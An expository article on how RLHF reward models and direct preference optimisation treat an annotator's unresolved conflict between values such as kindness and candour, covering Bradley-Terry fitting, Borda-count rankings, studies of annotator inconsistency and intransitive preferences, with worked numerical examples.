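# Keeping one annotator's unresolved conflicts in a reward model instead of averaging them

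## How does a reward model turn one person's judgements into a single score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as tact, which nobody can write down as a formula but which a reader can recognise when comparing two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between answers from people called annotators, and fit a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Last, developers train the language model further so that its answers score well. In this step researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible answer to a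 prompt a probability.

A reward model gives each answer a single score. An annotator, however, may judge an answer good by one of her values and bad by another, and she may never have decided which value should take priority. This problem is about as old as the use of reward models for general-purpose assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) showed people two replies at a time and typically asked them to pick the most helpful and honest one, so a single choice had to cover both standards. They also warned that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are ambiguous criteria and that the best behaviour would be a compromise between them. Their example is a conflict between helping the user and avoiding harm to other people. An annotator's conflict between her own values is a related case.

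### A weak chapter and three replies

Suppose that someone has received a chapter of a friend's novel. The chapter is weak, and she asks an AI model to draft a reply. An annotator then judges three drafts: warm praise, gentle and specific criticism, and a blunt verdict. On some occasions she judges by kindness and on others by candour. Each of these is a frame, the value or standard that governs a particular judgement. Kindness governs with probability 0.6 and candour with probability 0.4, and the drafts have these values for her:

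| Reply | Value under kindness | Value under candour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 10 | 0 |
| Gentle, specific criticism | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt verdict | 0 | 0.5 |

Within a frame, the annotator always picks the reply with the higher value. Under kindness, she ranks praise first, gentle criticism second and the blunt verdict last. Under candour, she ranks gentle criticism first, the blunt verdict second and praise last.

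The numbers are invented, but putting both columns on one scale makes a substantive assumption that a unit of kindness is worth a unit of candour. Multiplying the candour column by twenty leaves every choice she would make within either frame unchanged, yet it reverses the order of the averages. On the original figures, praise averages 6 and gentle criticism 1. After the change, praise still averages 6, but gentle criticism averages 8.6. Economists face a similar problem with groups. Lambert notes that some attempts to escape the impossibility theorems about collective choice assume that one person's utility is comparable with another's. The table relies on a parallel assumption about two frames within one person, and nothing in the annotator's choices could confirm it.

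### From comparisons to scores

Annotators seldom write down numbers like those in the table. In the standard procedure, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews before proposing a variant, the language model produces two answers to a prompt and an annotator marks the one she prefers. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early project with an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced each response to a binary signal before training the reward model. So when our annotator compares praise with gentle criticism, a nine-point win for praise under kindness and a one-point loss under candour each leave one mark in the data.

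To get from marks to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that the annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Equal scores give a chance of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, present the model as a common way to allow for people who are noisy or inconsistent: there is one utility for each answer, and choices scatter around it, most widely where two utilities lie close together.

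Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and training lowers the average loss. In the example this takes one line. Let the annotator compare only praise and gentle criticism, many times over, and write d for the score of praise minus the score of gentle criticism. She picks praise in 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the average loss is

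−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)).

The loss has slope σ(d) − 0.6 with respect to d, so it is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This holds for any pair of answers taken alone. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same method for the models behind many image generators, shows that lowering this loss is equivalent to bringing the predicted choice probabilities closer to the human win rates in the data.

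She prefers gentle criticism to the blunt verdict under both frames, so she picks it every time. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the gap between their scores widens, and no finite gap is best. In their theoretical work, Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a unique solution.

Only differences between the fitted scores matter. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. The 0.41 therefore reflects how often warm praise won, not how good it is. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and its input is the text of the prompt and the answer. That input doesn't include the frame that governed a judgement,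 so the frame is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement without reaching the reward model.

In practice, reward models learn from the pooled choices of many annotators and interpolate across many prompts that no annotator has seen twice. The arithmetic for one pair depends on neither, so it also applies when a single person made every comparison in the dataset.

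### From scores to a policy

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to earn high scores while staying close to a reference policy, normally the instruction-following model from the first step. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy produces, E is the average over both, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

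This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Call the right-hand side π\*. For each prompt, some rearranging turns the objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The divergence in the first is never negative and vanishes only when π and π\* are identical, so the best policy is π\*. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and a small β makes the growth steep.

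Computing Z(x) is impractical for a language model because the sum runs over every possible text, so developers usually approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This works because Z(x) cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. The method still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it handles an annotator's conflicts no better than a separate reward model does.

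The earlier two replies have scores that differ by 0.41. If the reference policy produces them equally often, then with β = 1 the trained policy sends praise with probability 0.6 and gentle criticism with probability 0.4. This reproduces the annotator's wavering across users, although any one friend gets only praise or only criticism. With β = 0.1, the 1.5 to 1 ratio of praise to criticism is raised to the tenth power, which makes it about 58 to 1. The policy then sends praise 98 per cent of the time, although the annotator favoured it only six times in ten.

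Developers often want this kind of sharpening. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Suppressing the misconception is a gain because it is false, but it is less clear that the 40 per cent of candid judgements are wrong.

### Other ways to get sixty out of a hundred

Everything so far depends only on the win rate, and a win rate of 60 per cent can arise in several ways. A hundred annotators with settled views would produce it if sixty of them favoured praise. A single annotator would produce it if she chose praise in her first sixty judgements, then came to think it condescending and rejected it in the next forty. An annotator who favoured praise all along would also produce it if she misread the task or pressed the wrong button forty times in a hundred. The reward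 model fits the same gap of 0.41 in all three cases.

An annotator has a within-person conflict when she would defend two opposing verdicts on the same case and has not settled which should prevail. The annotator in the example would defend both her kind verdict and her candid one on the same friend's chapter. If one of them were a slip, she would withdraw it once she noticed, and if she had changed her mind, she would defend only her later verdict. When separate annotators disagree, there may be nobody who holds both views. There might also be no conflict if her verdicts varied with a relevant fact, for example if she favoured praise for a friend who writes for pleasure and criticism for one about to approach publishers.

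Some research draws these distinctions differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differences between annotators, differences between objectives and random error as separate examples of hidden context, and represent each by a variable that is not available to the reward model. Their case of several objectives is closest to the annotator's two frames, but it concerns a dataset that developers assembled from comparisons made for helpfulness and others made for harmlessness. Applying it to one person assumes that her standard changes between comparisons, as it does in the dataset. Lambert observes that human preferences drift constantly and that labelling many examples in a row can itself shift them, while the usual training treats the judgements as independent.

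There is some evidence that people do switch. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research in which people asked about politics have a range of considerations rather than one true attitude. They answer from whichever considerations are salient at that moment, so their answer may differ at another. This mechanism is close to the one in the example. But the evidence comes from opinion surveys, and *Position* grants that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. Drawing on different considerations also doesn't show that a person's views conflict, since she may do it because she has no real view.

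### Human comparisons alongside AI feedback and rubrics

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as part of a larger training sequence that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Even the preference data often comes from an AI model instead of a person. He estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Leading developers' mix of the two is not public. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. He expects projects that grow large to keep needing people.

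Having an AI model make the judgements does not by itself remove the conflict. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model compares two answers using a principle drawn at random from a written list. If one principle favours kindness and the next favours candour, and the reward model learns from the verdicts without the principles, the data has the same structure as the annotator's.

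A rubric instead lists criteria for a particular prompt, often with a numerical weight on each, and an AI judge marks the answer against them. For the novel chapter, the criteria might include acknowledging the friend's effort and naming the main weakness. This at least keeps kindness and candour as separate items. But training then adds the weighted marks into one number, and whoever wrote the weights has settled the conflict in advance.

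### Average the verdicts or keep them apart?

A reward model can average the annotator's verdicts or keep them apart. Averaging is a reasonable choice because the standard training objective requires a single number. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of how developers read annotations, accept that a person who chooses the same answer in 75 per cent of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. On this view, the annotator's 60 per cent is also a weak preference.

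The problem is that the 60 per cent in the example measures how often kindness happened to guide her judgement, and she has never endorsed it as the weight kindness deserves. If the instructions had put her in a more candid mood, so that kindness guided her 40 per cent of the time, the gap would have been −0.41 and the policy with β = 0.1 would have sent gentle criticism 98 per cent of the time, even though her values were the same. Keeping the verdicts separate would at least let people inspect that reversal, but the friend would get no reply until someone or something chose between the frames. The question of who should choose is part of what some writers call the self-unalignment problem, the problem of aligning an AI system with a person whose own values conflict.

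## When an annotator contradicts herself, is it a conflict or noise?

An annotator may approve of a reply one week and reject it the next. A developer has good reason to keep both judgments if each reflects a different value she holds, but little reason if one was a mistake or she has no opinion about the reply.

Social scientists have argued for sixty years about unstable answers, mostly to surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues apply that work to RLHF. They start with the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at another time. Many of them seemed to have no attitude to measure. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and say people give them to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

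The psychologist Paul Slovic explained unstable answers differently. In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, he argued that people build a preference when asked for one, using whichever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. One sign of this is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B in a direct comparison but score B higher when they rate each on a scale. On this view, both of a person's answers can rest on things she cares about, so Slovic's account fits the annotator who wavers between kindness and candour about a friend's novel better than Converse's does.

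### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types by how much they reveal about the annotator's values. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demands an answer | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
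| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever is salient | A noncommittal answer about Kanye West, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, using methods that allow for plural values |

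The table has no row for an unresolved conflict. The annotator's verdicts on warm praise resemble a constructed preference, because they depend on which value is salient when she judges. They also resemble a genuine preference, because she holds both values and would defend either verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to stay stable over time, survive rewording, predict what the person does and fit the person's related attitudes. Her overall verdict on praise fails the test of stability. But her kind verdicts and her candid verdicts, taken separately, could each pass all four tests.

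The Kanye West case has the same ambiguity. A user asked whether he was a good role model, and the chatbot answered that it had no strong opinion and that assessing someone's character requires looking at their actions over time. A reader could call this balanced or evasive, and the researchers suggest that the annotator's score depended on which description stood out to her. Her two scores, 87 and 54, are compatible with either a conflict or noise. If she values both even-handedness and plain answers and has never decided between them, she has a within-person conflict. If she had not thought about such questions before, she may have improvised both scores.

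The label matters because it affects how a developer handles the annotator's verdicts. The suggested approach is to train on them if her preference is genuine, but to try to improve the question if her preference is constructed. A new wording might well make her answers consistent by bringing the same value to mind every time, but the conflict would then disappear from the data without her having resolved it.

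The researchers took moderate scores and a moderate gap as signs of a genuine but unsettled attitude, a criterion that works worst for sharp conflicts. In the example of the novel, warm praise is worth 10 to the annotator under kindness and nothing under candour, so her scores would swing across the whole scale and her attitude would look less genuine than that of somebody mildly torn. The researchers' formal notation has a similar limitation. It allows an underlying preference to favour one answer, favour the other or be absent, and a person with two opposed preferences fits none of these. They present the notation as a simplification, and a fourth value could be added.

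### Contradictions in two datasets

To find out how common contradictions are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Few datasets ask the same person to judge the same thing twice, so they looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no annotator had seen the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

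By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. Neither figure counts only people contradicting themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the annotator gave different scores to different replies, as annotators are expected to do.

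The PluriHarms figure has a different weakness. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In one of these four, the first prompt asked how a school recorded its pupils' grades, and the second asked what personal details the school kept about them. An annotator who scored the second 20 points higher agreed with the researchers' ranking, but her scores were still counted as one of the 240 contradictions. The percentages in the paper's appendix imply that about 106 of the 240 are of this kind.

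The remaining three pairs give a better test, since the researchers judged the prompts in each to be equivalent. Here 29 per cent of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30. In the most extreme case, an annotator rated two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. But these two requests may not be equivalent. Annotators gave the first an average of 80 and the second 65, while the averages within each of the other two pairs differed by about a point or less. The first request mentions ignoring alarms, which people may have found worse. Two texts with very similar embeddings concern much the same subject but can still contain different requests. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that independent validation would help.

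The PRISM counts also contain a discrepancy that the paper does not explain. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs instead of 683, with 55 per cent of them inconsistent instead of 20. Until someone explains the difference, PRISM is evidence that annotators sometimes give conflicting scores, but not of how often they do.

The researchers then kept only cases in which the same annotator had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57 per cent), 14 as constructed preferences (32 per cent), four as artifacts (9 per cent) and one as a genuine preference.

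Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand. For each one, they noted the kind of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of the scores, whether several standards conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such a thing, then made an overall judgement. They describe this step as interpretive and give no measure of agreement between independent coders. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight factual ones, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, contested values or creative tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this pattern as evidence that their types are meaningful, but it results partly from their method, because they considered the kind of content when assigning the types.

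Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed and one as genuine. The 57 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects small talk and simple facts. It is not evidence that 57 per cent of an annotator's contradictions about tact, honesty or harm would be empty. It also covers only large contradictions, since the researchers did not classify repeats on which the annotator's scores agreed.

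Some of the 44 may not be contradictions. The matching used the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the earlier conversation. One annotator thanked a chatbot for its "very helpful advice" and scored its polite acknowledgement 100 one time and 50 another. The researchers call this a non-attitude, but if the preceding advice was good the first time and poor the second, she may have been scoring the advice. This explanation is less plausible for the three "Hello" scores, because a greeting usually opens the conversation.

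### Noise that leans one way

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over enough annotators does not cancel out contradictions in judgements of harm, as it would if they were pure noise. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of her own ratings. Annotators below the median on this ratio, whom the researchers treat as more consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than annotators above it did.

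If inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient, a developer who discards them also makes the reward model stricter. The researchers describe filtering as moving average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. If both halves contributed equally, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half as much.

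However, the measure does not use repeated questions. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between mild and grave requests within a theme will have widely spread scores and so will score as inconsistent, while one who rates everything in the theme close to 100 will look steady. This may explain some of the link between consistency and severity. The comparison is also between people, so it can only suggest what would happen to one person's conflict. If an annotator wavers because she sees both the danger of a request and a legitimate use for it, a filter for steadiness would tend to remove her.

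The same analysis produced the paper's most quoted result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Since both filters flipped verdicts, some of the effect may come from halving the pool itself. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much.

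A defender of standard practice can reply that reward modelling already has tools for unstable judgements. In a random-utility model, such as the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's value to a person is drawn at random each time she judges it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that the Bradley-Terry model results when the draws follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a fixed shape. The paper also proposes a reward model whose distributions can have several peaks, to allow for disagreement among annotators. Two peaks might equally represent one annotator's two frames, although the paper does not propose that use.

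So a flexible enough model of this family can fit very unstable scores. It would give wide distributions to both the greeting and the answer about Kanye West. A developer has reason to discard the first distribution and keep the second, but she cannot tell from their widths which is which. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility reading for many constructed preferences, but object that it cannot separate these preferences from non-attitudes, or from shifts due to wording and order that a reward model should not learn. Their objection holds whether or not one accepts their counts, because it depends only on what the model receives as input.

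Annotators who passed attention checks still contradicted themselves, so carelessness alone does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not remove the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

### Asking the same person again

The direct way to measure self-agreement is to repeat the question after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like it when a chatbot uses remembered facts about them. Participants compared two replies to their own query, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent.

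Agreement was higher when the participant had first called one reply much better (34 of 46, or 74 per cent) than when she had called it slightly better (17 of 29, or 59 per cent). With so few people, this difference could be due to chance, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts it if "slightly better" means the two replies' scores are closer together.

The 12 strong preferences that people did not repeat are more interesting here, because a conflict between values can easily produce them if someone prioritises kindness in the first judgement and candour in the second. But some of these 12 answers may have changed only to "about the same", which the study also counted as a failure to agree. Because agreement was low, the researchers tested their reward models only on the strong preferences. This is a sensible way to get cleaner data, but it doesn't distinguish a strong preference from one side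 of a conflict.

People appear more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning, 18 for form and 16 for overall similarity. The average change was at most a third of a point. The annotators were judging similarity, not preference, so these results serve only as a contrast. Agreement was lowest for overall similarity, where annotators had to combine several aspects themselves, but a difference of two or three cases is too small to support a conclusion.

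Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that in a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent of them would cost $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, about twice the average in the memory study. They concede that repetition alone cannot distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, since both lower agreement.

### Choices that run in a circle

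An annotator can have a conflict and still give the same answer every time. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May discussed experimental evidence that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He argued that such circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by many criteria. He thought that in many economic situations, utility theory could not represent people's preferences even approximately.

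Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* credits May with the idea and illustrates it with a person who ranks three universities by research, teaching and outside impact. The same pattern appears in the annotator's preferences among the three replies about the novel if she has a third frame, brevity, which ranks the blunt verdict first, the warm praise second and the gentle, specific criticism last because it is longest. If she gives the three frames equal weight and goes with the majority in each comparison, praise beats gentle criticism on kindness and brevity, gentle criticism beats the blunt verdict on kindness and candour, and the blunt verdict beats praise on candour and brevity.

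An annotator could prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, and repeat those choices every time she is asked. A retest would show perfect agreement, but no set of scores can reproduce her choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. If she compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the reward model would predict an even chance for choices that she always makes the same way.

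People's preferences are sometimes circular. Nurmi describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky offered people five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Many participants chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles in the series, but the better odds between the first and the last. Which criterion decided the choice, prize or probability, depended on the pair.

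Careless people also produce circles. If someone has a settled ranking of three options but picks the wrong one with probability e in each comparison, her three choices form a circle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9 per cent if she errs one time in ten. An experimenter who tests many people will therefore find some circles even if everyone has a settled ranking.

Later experiments have tried to allow for this, with mixed results. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries over which preferences might be circular. They found that circular preferences could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on random but well-ordered choice. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, then compared four models that exclude circular preferences with four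 that allow them. According to the preprint, all the models that exclude them accounted better for the choices. Potential partners differ in many ways, so having several criteria is evidently not enough to make people's preferences circular.

None of these experiments used replies from an AI model. A single circle in an annotator's data would be weak evidence of conflict. The evidence would be stronger if the same circle appeared again in a separate round, because someone who errs independently one time in ten has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing it in both rounds.

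## What does standard training learn when the conflict is hidden?

Suppose an annotator's reversals come from a conflict between kindness and candour, not from carelessness or a change of mind. A developer who doesn't know this will train an ordinary reward model on the annotator's comparisons, which will give each reply one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank replies by Borda count, which is a reply's average probability of winning a comparison with the replies on offer. In the example of the novel, this ranking puts gentle criticism first, even though the annotator prefers praise to gentle criticism six times out of ten and praise has the highest average value.

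### The frame as a hidden variable

Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the value of answer a in hidden context z. The context follows a fixed probability distribution. In a given context, the annotator picks whichever answer has the higher value, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. The win rate p(a, b) is the probability, over all contexts, that she picks a over b:

p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ · P(u(a, z) = u(b, z)).

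In the example, z is the annotator's frame. Praise beats gentle criticism whenever that frame is kindness, so its win rate is 0.6. Praise also beats the blunt verdict at a rate of 0.6, and gentle criticism always beats the blunt verdict.

The mathematics is the same whether z varies between people or within one person, but the assumption that z always follows the same distribution is harder to defend for one person. A developer can assign annotators to comparisons at random, but nobody assigns frames, and reading a blunt draft may itself put the annotator in a candid mood. The result about Borda count still holds if the frame depends on the pair being compared, because it uses only the win rates. Her expected utility, however, is then not well defined, because there is no single set of probabilities with which to average a reply's values.

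### Why the scores follow Borda count

With n answers to choose from, the Borda count of answer a is

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ p(a, c),

where c runs over all n answers. This includes a itself, which counts as a tie, so p(a, a) = ½. The theorem is that the fitted scores satisfy r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

The proof starts from the usual Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs, plus the small penalty on squared scores. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Changing r(a) affects only the comparisons that involve a, and each of them contributes the predicted win rate minus the observed one. So for every answer a,

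λ · r(a) + Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0,

where c runs over the other answers and λ is the strength of the penalty, up to a constant. Comparing a with itself would add σ(0) − ½, which is zero, so the sum may as well run over all n answers. Moving the observed win rates to the right gives

λ · r(a) + Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = n · BC(a).

For every answer, the left side is the same function, λ · t + Σ σ(t − r(c)), evaluated at that answer's score t. This function increases with t, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue by contradiction from the same condition. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with a similar 2014 result that was not about hidden context.

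If the penalty is negligible, the left side of the equation is the number of wins the model predicts for an answer that is compared once with every answer, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Training therefore makes the model right about each answer's total, but the model can still be wrong about particular pairs.

### An unwanted draft decides between two others

The win rates and Borda counts for the three replies are as follows.

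| Reply | Against praise | Against gentle criticism | Against blunt verdict | Borda count | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 | 6 |
| Gentle, specific criticism | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.633 | 1 |
| Blunt verdict | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.2 |

The annotator chooses praise over gentle criticism more often than not, but she always chooses gentle criticism over the blunt verdict, and this raises gentle criticism's score above that of praise. Solving the equations without the penalty gives scores of 0 for praise, about 0.31 for gentle criticism and about −1.24 for the blunt verdict. The model predicts that she will choose gentle criticism over praise 58 per cent of the time, but she actually does so 40 per cent of the time. If a developer trains a policy on these scores with β = 0.1, starting from a reference policy that produces the three replies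 equally often, it will send gentle criticism about 95 per cent of the time.

If the developer leaves the blunt verdict out of the data, the Borda counts are 0.55 for praise and 0.45 for gentle criticism. The same procedure then produces a policy that sends praise 98 per cent of the time. Expected utility favours praise in both cases, and so does a simple majority of the annotator's direct comparisons.

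So a reply that the annotator never ranks first, and that the policy will almost never send, determines which of the other two the friend receives. Her judgements about praise and gentle criticism are the same in both datasets, and her conflict is unresolved in both. Only the drafts she was shown differ. It is hard to see why the existence of a blunt draft should make a letter of praise worse by her own standards.

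The example also suggests that a model's behaviour could flip between rounds of training. If praise and gentle criticism are equally common among the drafts, and the developer samples both members of each pair independently, gentle criticism ranks first once blunt verdicts make up more than a fifth of the drafts. An early policy that writes many blunt drafts would therefore lead to a reward model that favours gentle criticism, and training on that reward model would stop the policy writing blunt drafts. A new reward model fitted only to fresh comparisons from this policy would then favour praise. This follows from the arithmetic and is not an experimental finding.

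The reward model's choice of gentle criticism depends on which other drafts are available, even if that choice could be defended as a compromise. Without the blunt verdict, gentle criticism loses, although its value under each frame is unchanged. The defence is that gentle criticism is never the annotator's last choice among the three drafts, whereas praise is her last choice under candour, and that Askell and colleagues hoped for compromises between their standards.

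Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call the same tendency the promotion of mediocrity. In their example, three types of reader are equally common. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count. Its lead is small with these values, about 0.502 to 0.499, but a policy trained with a small enough β would amplify it. The three types could equally be three frames of one reader, who wants detail on some days and speed on others.

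### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, and the effect of relaxing them depends on which one is relaxed.

Shirali and colleagues prove that when some answers appear in the dataset more often than others, direct preference optimisation ranks answers by a Borda count weighted by those frequencies. In one of their examples, the first answer is worth 6 to one type of person and 3 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth 4 to both. The second has the highest average, but raising the third answer's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 per cent is enough to make the method rank the first highest. More data would not help, because the example already assumes an infinite amount.

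To see how often this matters, they took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much groups of respondents valued each option. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20 per cent) and the top choice for 136 (9 per cent). For half of those 306 questions, a fairly modest departure from uniform sampling was enough. These results compare groups of people answering opinion questions, so we can't infer from them how often one annotator's frames would produce a reversal. But they suggest that the novel example is neither very rare nor typical.

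The two answers in a pair must still be sampled independently. Suppose the blunt verdict appeared only with gentle criticism, and this pair was as common as praise with gentle criticism. Gentle criticism would win 70 per cent of its comparisons and praise 60 per cent, yet praise would get the higher score. The model could fit these two pairs separately because praise and the blunt verdict would never be compared. In the proof, the left side of the equation would no longer be the same function for every answer.

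Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain more generally what happens when no scores fit the data. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a set of win rates only if there is a positive number h(a) for each answer such that

p(a, b) / p(b, a) = h(a) / h(b).

This means the odds must multiply along a chain. The annotator chooses praise over gentle criticism at odds of 1.5 to 1, and over the blunt verdict at the same odds. To meet this condition, she would have to choose gentle criticism and the blunt verdict equally often when comparing the two, but she always chooses gentle criticism. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. How the model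 ranks the replies can therefore depend on which comparisons a developer collects.

They tested this on two artificial datasets with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which obeyed the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached those best-fitting scores on both datasets. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the dataset that obeyed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the other. Collecting more comparisons from a conflicted annotator would likewise make her fitted scores more stable, but the model would still not fit her choices.

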